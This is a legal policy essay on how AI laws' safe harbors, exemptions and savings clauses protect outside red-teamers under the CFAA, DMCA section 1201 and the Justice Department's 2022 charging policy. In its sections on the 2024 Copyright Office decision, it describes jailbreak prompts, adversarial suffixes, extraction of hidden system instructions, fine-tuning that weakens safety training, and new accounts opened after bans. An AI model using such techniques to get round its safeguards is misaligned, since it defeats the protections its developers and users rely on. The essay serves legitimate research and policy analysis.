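# Safe harbors in AI bills that protect less than they appear to

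## What safe harbors, exemptions and savings clauses do

AI laws often contain clauses that protect some of the people the law would otherwise cover. A safe harbor shields people from specified legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. An exemption takes a person or activity outside a law's scope, and a savings clause preserves an existing right, defense or law. Legislators write these clauses for researchers who look for faults in AI systems, companies that attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and developers who publish models for anyone to download. A clause's value depends on its conditions and on what its beneficiaries could already do without it. Some new laws contain such clauses but still leave the beneficiaries with less protection than they had before.

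### An outside tester and the possible claims

Suppose a researcher spends a week prompting a popular chatbot to see whether it will reveal personal data about real people. The researcher is an outside tester, with no job or contract at the company that makes the chatbot. The company notices and closes the researcher's account. The researcher opens a second account with another email address, finishes the work and publishes the results.

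Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts used for public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests pointed to a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. When OpenAI sought to dismiss a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, it alleged that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking.

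The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American federal law against hacking. It makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access, and it lets victims of certain kinds of damage or loss sue. The Act, as published on GovInfo, exempts the lawfully authorized work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no exemption for researchers.

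The tester's first account is fairly safe under this Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with access to a computer does not violate the Act just by using that access for a purpose the owner forbids. But Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) call the Act's application to adversarial attacks on AI a significant open question in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*. The second account is riskier because the company has by then revoked the tester's access. In the *Power Ventures* case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated a firm's continued access to Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter as unauthorized. In March 2026, a district judge relied on that case to order the AI company Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by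 the Platform*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit vacated that order in August 2026. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges reasoned that Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. They distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. The ruling therefore offers little reassurance to the tester, who is a user.

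A second possible claim comes from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, forbids circumventing access controls, which are technical measures, such as encryption or a password, that control access to a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* gives the example of decrypting a Blu-ray disc to watch it on an unauthorized device. Under the statutory text in the Office's *Chapter 12*, an injured party can sue for actual damages or for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, and a willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain is a crime. Software is a copyrighted work, so getting past a technical barrier in front of a chatbot could in principle count as circumvention. However, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that using prompts to get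 past a model's guardrails and opening a new account after a ban do not by themselves violate section 1201.

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to establish. OpenAI's *Education terms* forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Google's terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service*, forbid fake accounts, and also forbid jailbreaking and adversarial prompting "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs". A contract claim may not be worth much money, though. Xiao and colleagues cite a ruling that the social media company X could recover neither direct nor special damages from a research organization over an alleged breach of X's terms. For many testers, a ban is the heavier penalty, and a company can impose one without suing.

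Using a false name on the second account could be fraud. Federal wire fraud requires a material deception, made with intent to defraud, that would deprive the victim of money or property if it worked. The Supreme Court has counted confidential business information as property. But Xiao and colleagues point to a federal appeals court that threw out a fraud claim against undercover reporters because their only scheme was to expose bad practices.

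Finally, producing the output can itself be an offence. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for certain kinds of content is illegal in some jurisdictions whatever the purpose, particularly with image and video systems. A tester who looked for illegal images instead of leaked personal data would face that risk from the first successful prompt.

### Who must prove what, and when

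Several kinds of provision could help the tester with some of these claims. They differ most in what happens once somebody makes an accusation.

| Kind of provision | Who must prove what | When it protects | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition that leaves an activity out | The accuser must prove that the activity falls inside the definition | From the start | Everyone who brings a case under that law |
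| Exemption | Depends on the drafting; often the accused must prove that it applies | From the start in principle, but sometimes only after a case has begun | Everyone who brings a case under that law |
| Affirmative defense | The accused must raise it and prove it | After a case has begun | Only those who bring the claims it covers |
| Savings clause | Whoever relies on the older right or law must make it out on its own terms | Whenever the older right or law would have applied | Courts that interpret the new law |
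| Prosecutor's policy | Nobody proves anything in court; the prosecutor weighs the evidence | Before charges, for as long as the policy lasts | That prosecutor's office |

A definition gives the strongest protection of the five. The CFAA's definition of "computer" excludes "a portable hand held calculator", so a person who tampers with a calculator does not have to show good faith, a research purpose or anything else. The requirement that access be "without authorization" helps the accused in a similar way, because it is part of the violation. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists it among the things a plaintiff must show. If a company sues a tester and cannot show it, the tester wins without having to justify the research.

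A provision labeled an exemption can work as an affirmative defense. The federal pensions statute prohibits transactions between a retirement plan and the firms that serve it, and a separate section lists more than twenty exemptions, including one for services at a reasonable price. Employees sued Cornell over such transactions, and in *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025) the Supreme Court held that they did not have to allege that the price was unreasonable. Mann explains in *Justices clarify pleading rules for retirement-plan litigation* that the defendant had to plead and prove the exemptions because Congress had set them apart from the prohibition. The exceptions in section 1201 for encryption research and security testing also stand apart from the ban, so a researcher who relied on one would probably carry the same burden, at least in a civil suit.

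That burden costs defendants money even when they are bound to win. In a concurring opinion quoted by October Three, a benefits consultancy, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that "getting by a motion to dismiss is often the whole ball game", because defendants often settle cases they expect to win to avoid the cost of discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial). Under the Court's main opinion, judges can limit the burden by requiring the plaintiff to answer a claimed exemption with specific facts, dismissing suits that identify no injury, and, in clear cases, punishing plaintiffs who ignore an obvious exemption. The defendant still needs a lawyer for all of these. Xiao and colleagues note that universities may press researchers to back off from a project so that the institution does not become the test case.

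Savings clauses can help or hurt a tester. Section 1201 contains one that favors people accused of infringement: "Nothing in this section shall affect rights, remedies, limitations, or defenses to copyright infringement". Section 1205 preserves every federal and state law that protects individuals' privacy online, and bars using the chapter as a defense under those laws. A tester who extracts strangers' personal data from a chatbot could therefore still face a privacy claim.

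A prosecutor's policy is not part of the statute. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases over good-faith security research, but that does not limit the chatbot company's ability to sue.

### Five questions for any clause

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes safe harbor provisions as shielding good-faith security researchers from legal risk when they report vulnerabilities responsibly. That describes the aim fairly, but whether a particular clause achieves it depends on the answers to five questions.

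1. Whom does it cover? The CFAA's exemption names law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The matching exemption in section 1201 also covers people working under a government contract, so a private firm that tests a model for a federal agency has a clear place in one law and an uncertain place in the other.

2. For what purpose? Many protections cover only "security" research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or toxic output may not count. The tester who looks for leaked personal data has a better argument than a colleague who looks for racial bias, though both may type similar prompts into the same system.

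3. With whose permission? The security testing exception in section 1201 requires the authorization of the computer's owner or operator, while the encryption exception asks only for a good-faith effort to obtain authorization. The difference is large. Under the first rule, a company that expects an embarrassing result can refuse, and a tester whom it has already banned cannot qualify.

4. Against which claims and which claimants? A company can promise not to sue, but as Longpre and colleagues stress, such a promise covers civil liability and not crimes. A statute can lift one claim and leave the rest: the security testing exception does nothing about breach of contract, and it falls away if the same act violates the CFAA. Nor does protection from lawsuits keep an account open. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside scrutiny of AI companies, argues for that reason that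 safe harbors should cover suspensions as well as legal liability.

5. What was the baseline? The baseline is what the person could lawfully do, and which defenses they had, before the clause and the law around it. It is the easiest question to skip, since the answer lies outside the clause.

### Better off, no different, or worse off

Compared with the baseline, a clause and the law around it can add protection, change nothing, or leave the beneficiaries worse off. A rule barring both prosecutors and the company from bringing CFAA claims over the tester's second account would add protection, because that account puts the tester at real legal risk. A rule allowing people to test a chatbot with the company's permission would change almost nothing under the CFAA, because permission already defeats a claim of unauthorized access.

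A clause that changes nothing can still have some use. Xiao and colleagues doubt that the Justice Department's policy altered enforcement, but think it can signal that the research is legitimate, which may well reassure a nervous university lawyer. But a tester may mistake that reassurance for immunity and rely on it against a claim the clause doesn't cover.

A protective clause can come with a loss, most commonly when a bill creates a new offence and the clause is a narrow exception to it. Federal copyright law had no general ban on breaking digital locks until 1998, when Section 1201 introduced one with exceptions for some kinds of research. The exceptions leave researchers better off than the ban alone would. But researchers who fit an exception are at best as free as they were in 1997, with new conditions to meet, and those who don't fit one have lost some of their legal freedom. Supporters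 of a bill tend to compare it with a ban that has no exceptions, while critics tend to compare it with the earlier law. The critics' comparison is the better test when legislators pass the ban and the exception as one package, particularly if the exception helped to win the votes. If the ban would have passed anyway, the exception deserves credit for the research it kept legal.

A safe harbor can also weaken protection through negative implication, the inference that whatever a list of exceptions leaves out is forbidden. Suppose Congress amended the CFAA to provide that red-teaming an AI model with the developer's consent is not a violation. At present, a tester can argue that typing prompts into a chatbot open to the public is never unauthorized access, whatever the prompts contain. After the amendment, the company's lawyers could reply that Congress would have had little reason to permit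 testing with consent unless testing without it was unlawful. A court need not accept this inference, which gives way when the text or context supports a different reading. Drafters can also block it by stating that the clause implies nothing about conduct it does not mention. Without that statement, the tester may have to litigate a point that the old text left open.

Researchers can also lose protection when a narrow defense replaces a broad one. A statute might make it unlawful to probe an AI model for personal data, but give good-faith researchers a defense if they notify the developer first, keep none of the data and wait ninety days before publishing. The tester would have defeated a CFAA claim over the first account because the company could not prove a lack of authorization. Under the new statute, the tester must prove all three conditions, and would lose by publishing on day eighty.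 The effect depends largely on whether the new defense is exclusive. If it applies "in addition to" any other defense, the tester can still raise older arguments, such as fair use or consent, wherever they fit the new claim. If it is exclusive, the tester cannot raise them, and if the statute does not specify, the tester will not know which rule applies until a court decides.

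## Copyright law's research exceptions and the 2024 decision on AI testing

Congress wrote research exceptions into section 1201 from the start, so researchers and courts have had more than 25 years to test them. The section bans getting past an access control, and it also bans making or supplying a program or device designed mainly for that purpose. Three permanent exceptions, in subsections (f), (g) and (j), let researchers do some of what the bans forbid, and every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions from the first ban. AI researchers asked for one in 2024. The Librarian refused, but for reasons that probably protect most of them better than the exemption they had drafted.

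### Three permanent exceptions

Subsection (f) covers reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to learn how it works. It protects only people who have lawfully obtained the right to use a copy of the program and who circumvent its access controls "for the sole purpose" of finding the elements they need to make an independently created program work with other programs. Those elements must not have been readily available to them already, and the analysis must not infringe copyright. A programmer writing a compatible media player may qualify, but a researcher who takes apart a hiring app to see how it ranks applicants does not, because the aim isn't compatibility. A programmer who wants to make a compatible product and also publish a paper on the original's flaws does not meet the sole-purpose requirement.

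Subsection (g) covers encryption research, defined as work to identify and analyze flaws in the encryption of copyrighted works. Researchers must have lawfully obtained the encrypted copy, must need to circumvent its protection to do the research, and must have made "a good faith effort to obtain authorization" beforehand. A researcher who is refused can still qualify, but asking warns the company and gives its lawyers time to object. Researchers who meet these conditions may still not be protected, because a court must also weigh several factors, including how they spread the findings and whether and when the copyright owner received notice of them. Another factor is whether the researcher is studying, employed or "appropriately trained or experienced" in the field, which favors a professor over a self-taught hobbyist who found the same flaw.

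Subsection (j), on security testing, sounds the most useful for red-teaming but has the hardest condition to meet, which is authorization from the computer's owner or operator. People who buy a router can authorize tests on it themselves, but a chatbot runs on the company's machines, so the tester needs the company's permission. The exception is more useful when the computer and the software on it belong to different people. A hospital, for example, can let a tester break the lock on a vendor's program on the hospital's computers without asking the vendor. Here too, the tester's sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. A court must also consider whether the tester used the results solely to promote the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer, so a tester who goes to the newspapers first has a weaker case.

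All three exceptions partly lift the ban on tools. Encryption researchers, for instance, may build a tool and give it to a collaborator.

In an early test, *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), the defendants had posted a DVD decryption program on a hacker magazine's website and invoked all three exceptions. The judge rejected each one because the defendants had done no reverse engineering or encryption research, and nobody had authorized them to test anything. Because the defendants were publishers, the case did little to show how a court would treat a real researcher.

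The best-known dispute involving real researchers ended without a ruling on the exceptions. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music and technology industry group, invited the public to try to remove the watermarks it planned to hide in songs. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, and his colleagues found ways to do so and gave up any claim to the prize money so that they could publish. In April 2001, shortly before they were due to present their paper, the Recording Industry Association of America warned them by letter that disclosure could expose them to action under the DMCA. They withdrew the paper, then sued for a declaration that they could publish it. The association said it had no intention of suing, the team presented the paper in August, and a federal judge dismissed the case because no live dispute remained.

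Although Felten's team had academic posts, an industry invitation and a place at a scholarly conference, subsection (g), the exception for encryption research, gave them only a weak defense against the letter. A watermark hides a signal in the music without scrambling it, so their work may not have counted as encryption research. The team did publish the paper, but the letter delayed it by about four months.

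The Copyright Office has since accepted much of the researchers' complaint. In 2015 it found that the conditions on the three exceptions excluded much legitimate security research. Its 2017 study of section 1201 recommended that Congress broaden the exceptions for encryption research and security testing, ease the permission requirements, and drop or clarify the lists of factors. Congress had not acted by the time the AI researchers made their request.

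### The three-yearly rulemaking and security research

Researchers who do not fit a permanent exception can ask for a temporary exemption. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, takes evidence and must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, before making a recommendation. The Librarian of Congress then decides.

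Under the standard set out in the Federal Register (2024), anyone who asks for an exemption must prove that the ban will more likely than not hinder noninfringing uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. Five factors guide the decision, including the ban's effect on research, the effect of circumvention on the market for the works, and anything else the Librarian considers appropriate.

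Exemptions last three years and lapse unless somebody petitions to renew them. Only one existing exemption drew no renewal petition in the 2024 cycle, according to the Register's recommendations in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). It had allowed people with physical disabilities to get past the locks on video games so they could use alternative controllers.

The exemptions lift the ban on breaking digital locks but not the ban on tools for breaking them, because under the statute a rulemaking exemption is no defense to a claim under any other provision. A company that sells software for breaking a lock therefore still violates section 1201, even when a qualifying researcher may break that lock. The ban also covers making tools, so it is unclear whether researchers may write their own. In this respect, the temporary exemptions allow less than the narrower permanent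 exceptions do.

The first broad exemption for security research came in 2015, and Felten was among the academics who had petitioned for it. It covered consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles and some medical devices. The 2018 rule dropped the list of devices. Researchers must still work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer system with the authorization of its owner or operator. They must act solely for good-faith security research, in an environment designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. The rule does not require credentials, and a researcher with a lawfully acquired device does not have to ask the manufacturer first.

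Until 2021, the exemption also required that the research not violate any other applicable law, including the CFAA. The 2021 rule replaced that condition with a notice that qualifying research may still incur liability under other laws, and that the exemption is neither a safe harbor from that liability nor a defense to it.

A researcher can face a CFAA suit under either version of the condition. Under the old one, a researcher who broke another law also lost the section 1201 exemption and so faced a second claim. A manufacturer could argue in a copyright suit that the research had violated the CFAA or an obscure state law, even if neither the computer's owner nor prosecutors had any complaint. Since 2021, breaking another law has had consequences only under that law, so researchers no longer have to defend their compliance with every other statute to win a copyright case. Subsections (g)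 and (j) still contain the old condition.

### What the AI researchers asked for

The security research exemption may not cover tests for bias. In the 2024 proceeding, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. He proposed no regulatory wording and did not appear at the hearings, so others made most of the case for it.

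HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for finding software flaws, joined the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy in asking the Copyright Office to cover research into other harmful output as well, such as sexual imagery, synthetic content and copyright infringement. A group of academics that included Longpre supported the Council's draft but preferred the word "trustworthiness" to "alignment" because it was broader and more common. The Council and OpenPolicy, the two organizations that offered wording, wanted the exemption to extend beyond generative AI.

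The supporters identified three obstacles: required accounts that companies can revoke, rate limits on how many prompts a user can send in a given time, and guardrails meant to stop a model from producing unwanted output. They argued that getting past any of these might count as circumvention, and that the legal risk discouraged researchers who already feared losing their accounts. They also argued that the research was fair use, which permits some unlicensed use of copyrighted works.

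The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner each wrote a letter affirming the value of the research. NTIA went further and supported an exemption in its *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024).

The opponents were a trade association of app developers (ACT), the two bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group of copyright owners who filed together as Joint Creators II. First, they objected that the request had no clear limits. Manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for any device "on which an AI system operates" might let people break the locks on films. Second, they argued that the supporters had not identified any access control that researchers needed to circumvent. They said the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, and counsel for Joint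 Creators II said at the hearing that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability". Third, they said that AI was too new an issue to settle in a copyright rulemaking and should be left to legislators.

Even if the Librarian had adopted the supporters' draft, it would not have helped an outside tester whom a chatbot company had banned. Like the security research exemption, the draft protected tests on lawfully acquired devices, or on other systems "with the authorization of the owner or operator". But the supporters' evidence was about companies that did not want the tests done, and the Register observed that a researcher who had the company's permission would not need an exemption.

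To address the problem, NTIA proposed a version without either limit. The Register replied that this would dramatically expand past exemptions, and that she would have "significant reservations" about authorizing circumvention on servers that researchers had no legal right to use. She cited the risk of abuse and the cost of running large AI models, which heavy testing could increase for companies that offer free or cheap services.

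### Why the Register refused

The Register first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that people reach over the internet, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, because the supporters had given no example of section 1201 hindering research on other kinds of AI or on integrated devices. Researchers who used Meta's open-weight models had reported no such trouble, and according to the supporters' own evidence, people chose those models because nobody could close their accounts.

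She agreed with the researchers that at least some of the software in these systems was probably copyrighted. She also thought that if the testing infringed copyright on its face, all four fair use factors would favor the researchers, and she called their research socially important. The petition failed on causation, because an exemption helps only if section 1201 is what stands in the way of the research, and the petition had not shown that it was.

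One difficulty was that companies can suspend accounts, change a model in the middle of a study or withhold information about which model they are running, whatever copyright law allows. The supporters had themselves cited the paper by Longpre and colleagues, which warns that legal safe harbors do not prevent suspensions. The Register used this warning against their case, reasoning that lifting section 1201 would not restore the research if researchers would lose their accounts anyway.

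The other difficulty was that the researchers did not seem to be circumventing anything. The statute defines an access control as a measure that, in its ordinary operation, requires a person to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to a work. Circumventing it means descrambling, decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without that authority. The Register applied these definitions to each of the three obstacles.

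Login systems are access controls, since a user has to enter a password or key. But researchers who open a new account after a ban enter a valid password, and most district courts that have considered the point have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user has no permission. Those courts reason that the login system has worked as its designers intended. The Register said, however, that section 1201 could apply to hacking the login system itself.

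In the Register's view, rate limits are not access controls, because they require users to hold back rather than to enter anything. One technique the researchers described, waiting longer after each error message, amounts to obeying the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. The Register found limited evidence on the other technique, switching between internet addresses, but noted that at least one court had rejected a similar claim because the defendants could still reach the service by other routes.

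The Register divided guardrails into filters that screen prompts or answers, hidden instructions that a company adds to each prompt, and training that makes a model less likely to give harmful answers. None of these requires a key from the user, and a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through. A jailbreak prompt, worded to draw out answers that the guardrails should prevent, passes through the system like any other prompt. The company may object to the result, but the Register saw that as a dispute over the company's terms of service.

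The closest case to traditional circumvention was the adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random text that researchers attach to a prompt the model would otherwise refuse. The Register thought that even this may not bypass the model's training any more than a cleverly worded question does. She took a similar view of fine-tuning, the further training of a model on new data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, but it sometimes does so by accident, which suggests that the safety training barely functioned as an access control in the first place.

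NTIA agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of jailbreak prompts. NTIA considered it circumvention for a researcher to use a jailbreak prompt to extract hidden instructions that a company has trained its model not to reveal. This argument is stronger than the general one about guardrails, because the hidden text could itself be a copyrighted work and the researcher gains access to it. The Register answered only that jailbreak prompting, as the evidence described it, was unlikely to fall under section 1201.

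### The evidence of harm

The supporters gave a few concrete examples, none of which involved a threat under section 1201. *Masterkey*, a study that tested jailbreak prompts on several chatbots, left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiments partly because repeated attempts led to suspended accounts. It did not say that the researchers wanted to get around the suspensions but held back for legal reasons. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating visual plagiarism. He opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept the subscription fees, but the Register found no evidence that it had threatened a section 1201 claim.

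She also listed studies that had tested jailbreak prompts on ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard with no apparent trouble. The paper by Longpre and colleagues described a chilling effect but gave no example of anyone dropping a project because of section 1201. OpenAI's hacking allegation against the *New York Times* did not clearly refer to that section.

NTIA gave more weight to the academics' statements that the law discouraged them, apart from the risk of a ban. Research that never took place is hard to document, and researchers who are afraid of being sued have little reason to announce what they would have done. But the Register wanted a concrete example, though not necessarily a lawsuit or threatening letter, particularly because she doubted that a claim would succeed. If a few researchers had described the studies they had abandoned, and why, they might have largely met her objection.

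Her last reason was that granting an exemption without better evidence could harm researchers "by implying that non-exempted uses violate section 1201 when they likely do not". She counted this against the petition under the fifth statutory factor.

The Librarian of Congress adopted the Register of Copyrights' recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal to grant the exemption was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

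### A finding compared with an exemption

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw the 2024 decision as good news for red-teamers. The Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the Copyright Office to confirm that common testing techniques do not violate section 1201, and it got that confirmation, which was one of the two things it wanted.

The finding has advantages over an exemption. It rests on what the statute means, so it applies to anyone who does the same things. A journalist, a student or a commercial red-teamer can rely on it without proving good faith, a research purpose or a safe testing environment. It does not expire after three years, as an exemption does. It should also help people who share tools, which an exemption could not have done. If a guardrail is not an access control, a program that generates jailbreak prompts does not fall under the ban on tools for getting past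 access controls.

The Register's reading is weaker than an exemption because it does not bind the courts. When the Librarian grants an exemption, the statute lifts the ban for the people it covers. A defendant can only offer the Register's reading to a judge as an argument. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told federal judges to interpret statutes for themselves and not to defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous. The Register also described her conclusions only as likely or apparent on the evidence before her. The rulings she cited on valid credentials came from district courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges.

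The finding probably helps testers who type prompts into a chatbot, even from a second account, more than the exemption the supporters drafted would have. That draft required the company's authorization, and a court might have inferred from it that testing without authorization was unlawful. The comparison with NTIA's version is closer. That version would have given good-faith researchers firm protection for three years but created some doubt about whether everyone else's testing was lawful, though an express disclaimer could have reduced that doubt.

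The refusal did leave some researchers worse off. The Register's position favors those who extract hidden instructions, but NTIA's does not, and an exemption would have settled the matter for a while. The finding also offers little to researchers who decrypt an AI model stored on a phone to test it for bias. The statute lists decryption as an example of circumvention, and the Register did not consider devices because nobody had given her evidence about them. If these researchers own the phone, they can use the security research exemption only by showing that bias is a security flaw. NTIA had asked the Register to read that exemption as covering at least some tests for biased or infringing output. She declined, partly because nobody had asked to expand it in the way the rulemaking requires.

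The Register added in a footnote that section 1201 does not cover opening new accounts after a ban, but that she was not approving the practice. She suggested that Congress might wish to act and invited researchers to return with better evidence.

### The next rulemaking

They have a chance to do so in the tenth proceeding, which the Office opened in June 2026. Petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's form, a petition needs only a short, plain statement of what the petitioner wants to do. The full legal argument and evidence come with the first round of comments, due on December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027 to respond, and replies are due a month later.

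The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the exemption requests into ten classes. It names only the class for software repair, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an AI exemption. A new petitioner would face the same question of causation, and would have to explain why researchers need an exemption from a ban that the Register thinks does not apply to them.

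The security research exemption looks likely to be renewed. It is listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition. If the Librarian agrees, the security research exemption will last until October 2030.

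## Promises not to prosecute, sue or ban researchers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no research exemption, so people who test others' systems depend for legal protection on how courts read the word "authorization", on a Justice Department policy against charging them, and on promises from the companies whose systems they test. The court rulings cover everyone, but the department can withdraw its policy, and companies choose which researchers their promises protect.

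### How courts read "authorization"

The CFAA's main rule on access prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization", as a thief with a stolen password does. It also prohibits exceeding authorized access, which means using permitted access to get or change information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". For years prosecutors and some appeals courts applied this second prohibition to people who were allowed to see the information but used it for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, ordinary users could commit a crime by violating a website's terms of service.

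The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was supposed to use only for police work. The Court overturned his conviction six to three because he was entitled to see license plate records, whatever his reason for looking. The majority called its test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," under which a person either may enter a given area of a computer or may not.

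In a footnote, however, the Court declined to decide whether a contract can close off access or only a technical barrier can. An AI company could try to exploit this by writing terms that withhold access from certain people instead of forbidding certain uses. For example, it might bar anyone from opening an account to test the model's safeguards.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the analytics firm hiQ copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, to predict which employees might quit. LinkedIn told it by letter to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that kept LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, because it doubted that anyone could view a public page "without authorization". That ruling was preliminary. The trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake accounts that its contractors used, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.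 The case offers limited help to AI testers because, as Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024, prominent AI models tend to require accounts, unlike search engines. Testers can rely on the Ninth Circuit's ruling more easily if the chatbot works without a login.

*Sandvig v. Barr* is closer to AI testing. Two computer scientists at Northeastern University planned to post fictitious jobs and applicants on hiring websites to see whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites' terms forbade fake profiles, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington to rule that prosecuting them would violate the First Amendment. In 2020 the judge avoided the constitutional question by holding that breaking a consumer website's terms of service does not violate the CFAA. Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, but *Van Buren* supported the same reading of the law a year later.

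None of these cases settles what happens to a tester who opens a second account after a ban. Van Buren still had a working login when he ran his search, and the hiring sites had not blocked the Northeastern researchers. LinkedIn did tell hiQ to stop, but the pages were public. *Power Ventures* is the closest precedent for the banned tester, and it favors the company that issued the ban.

The Act's exemption for law enforcement and intelligence agencies, in section 1030(f), helps very few testers. A state university is neither kind of agency. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the federal government, probably isn't either, so its staff need the developer's permission just as a graduate student does.

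### The 2022 charging policy, phrase by phrase

The charging policy that the Department of Justice announced in May 2022 defines good-faith security research almost word for word as the copyright exemption does, but does not require a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission. It can therefore, in principle, cover tests on a chatbot that runs on the company's own machines.

Researchers must access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction. The law firm WSGR pointed out that prosecutors therefore appear to keep the discretion to charge people with mixed motives. Most researchers have mixed motives, such as a doctoral student who wants a degree as well as a safer chatbot, or a consultant who also wants clients. The wording does not require prosecutors to overlook these motives, though a sensible prosecutor would.

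Researchers must also be looking for "a security flaw or vulnerability". This requirement is the main difficulty for AI research, because a leak of personal data fits that description but biased output probably does not. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A prompt that gets bomb-making instructions out of a model defeats a protective measure, which sounds like a security problem, but nobody has broken into anything and the harm comes from what the model writes.

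Researchers must do the work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The word "designed" helps a careful tester whose experiment goes wrong. The phrase doesn't mention harm to the company, so bad publicity for the company should not count against the tester. But a researcher who extracts strangers' phone numbers from a chatbot would be wise to plan how to store and delete them.

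Finally, researchers must use what they learn "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices or online services, or of the people who use them. "Primarily" is more lenient than "solely", and "safety" would fit most research on harmful output. But the condition on why researchers do the work mentions only security, so someone who tests a hiring system for racial bias could easily satisfy the last condition and still fail to qualify. The definition does not require researchers to notify the company before they publish, although using a discovery to extort the company would show bad faith.

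Bias testers may get more from a separate part of the policy, which covers terms of service and doesn't require a security purpose. Under it, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough by itself to justify charges, and neither is violating an access restriction in a site's terms. The first example is almost exactly what the Northeastern researchers wanted to do.

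But a company can undo much of this protection with a letter. WSGR reported that the policy permits charges against people who keep accessing a computer after they have received and understood "unambiguous written cease and desist communications". A second exception covers contracts and policies that "entirely prohibit" a person from accessing particular files or computers. An automated notice that closes one account may not be clear enough to count, but a lawyer's letter forbidding any further use probably would be. Both exceptions seem to apply only to the part of the policy on terms of service. After such a letter, a researcher looking for security flaws could therefore still rely on the first part of the policy, but a researcher looking for bias would have no protection left under it.

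The procedural rules may protect researchers more than the definition does. Every federal prosecutor must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If the section advises against the charge, the prosecutor must inform the Deputy Attorney General and in some cases needs that official's approval. So a company cannot get a researcher charged just by persuading a local federal prosecutor. But these are internal rules, and a defendant cannot have a case thrown out because the department broke them.

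### Claims the policy does not stop

A company can still sue under section 1030(g), usually if its loss is at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of an investigation can be enough. In *Power Ventures*, the court counted the hours that Facebook's staff spent analyzing and responding to the intrusion. Testers can cite *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court observed that the Act's definition of loss focuses on technological harms such as corrupted files. A company may struggle to show such a harm if its chatbot works exactly as it did before the test.

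WSGR argued that the policy could increase researchers' exposure to private suits, because it highlights the department's view that the Act technically applies to their work. A company's lawyer could say that nobody promises not to prosecute something lawful. This is a real example of negative implication, but not a very worrying one, because judges do not defer to prosecutors' readings of criminal statutes and the policy does not change the statute. The policy helps researchers who would otherwise have faced a federal investigation far more than this argument could hurt them.

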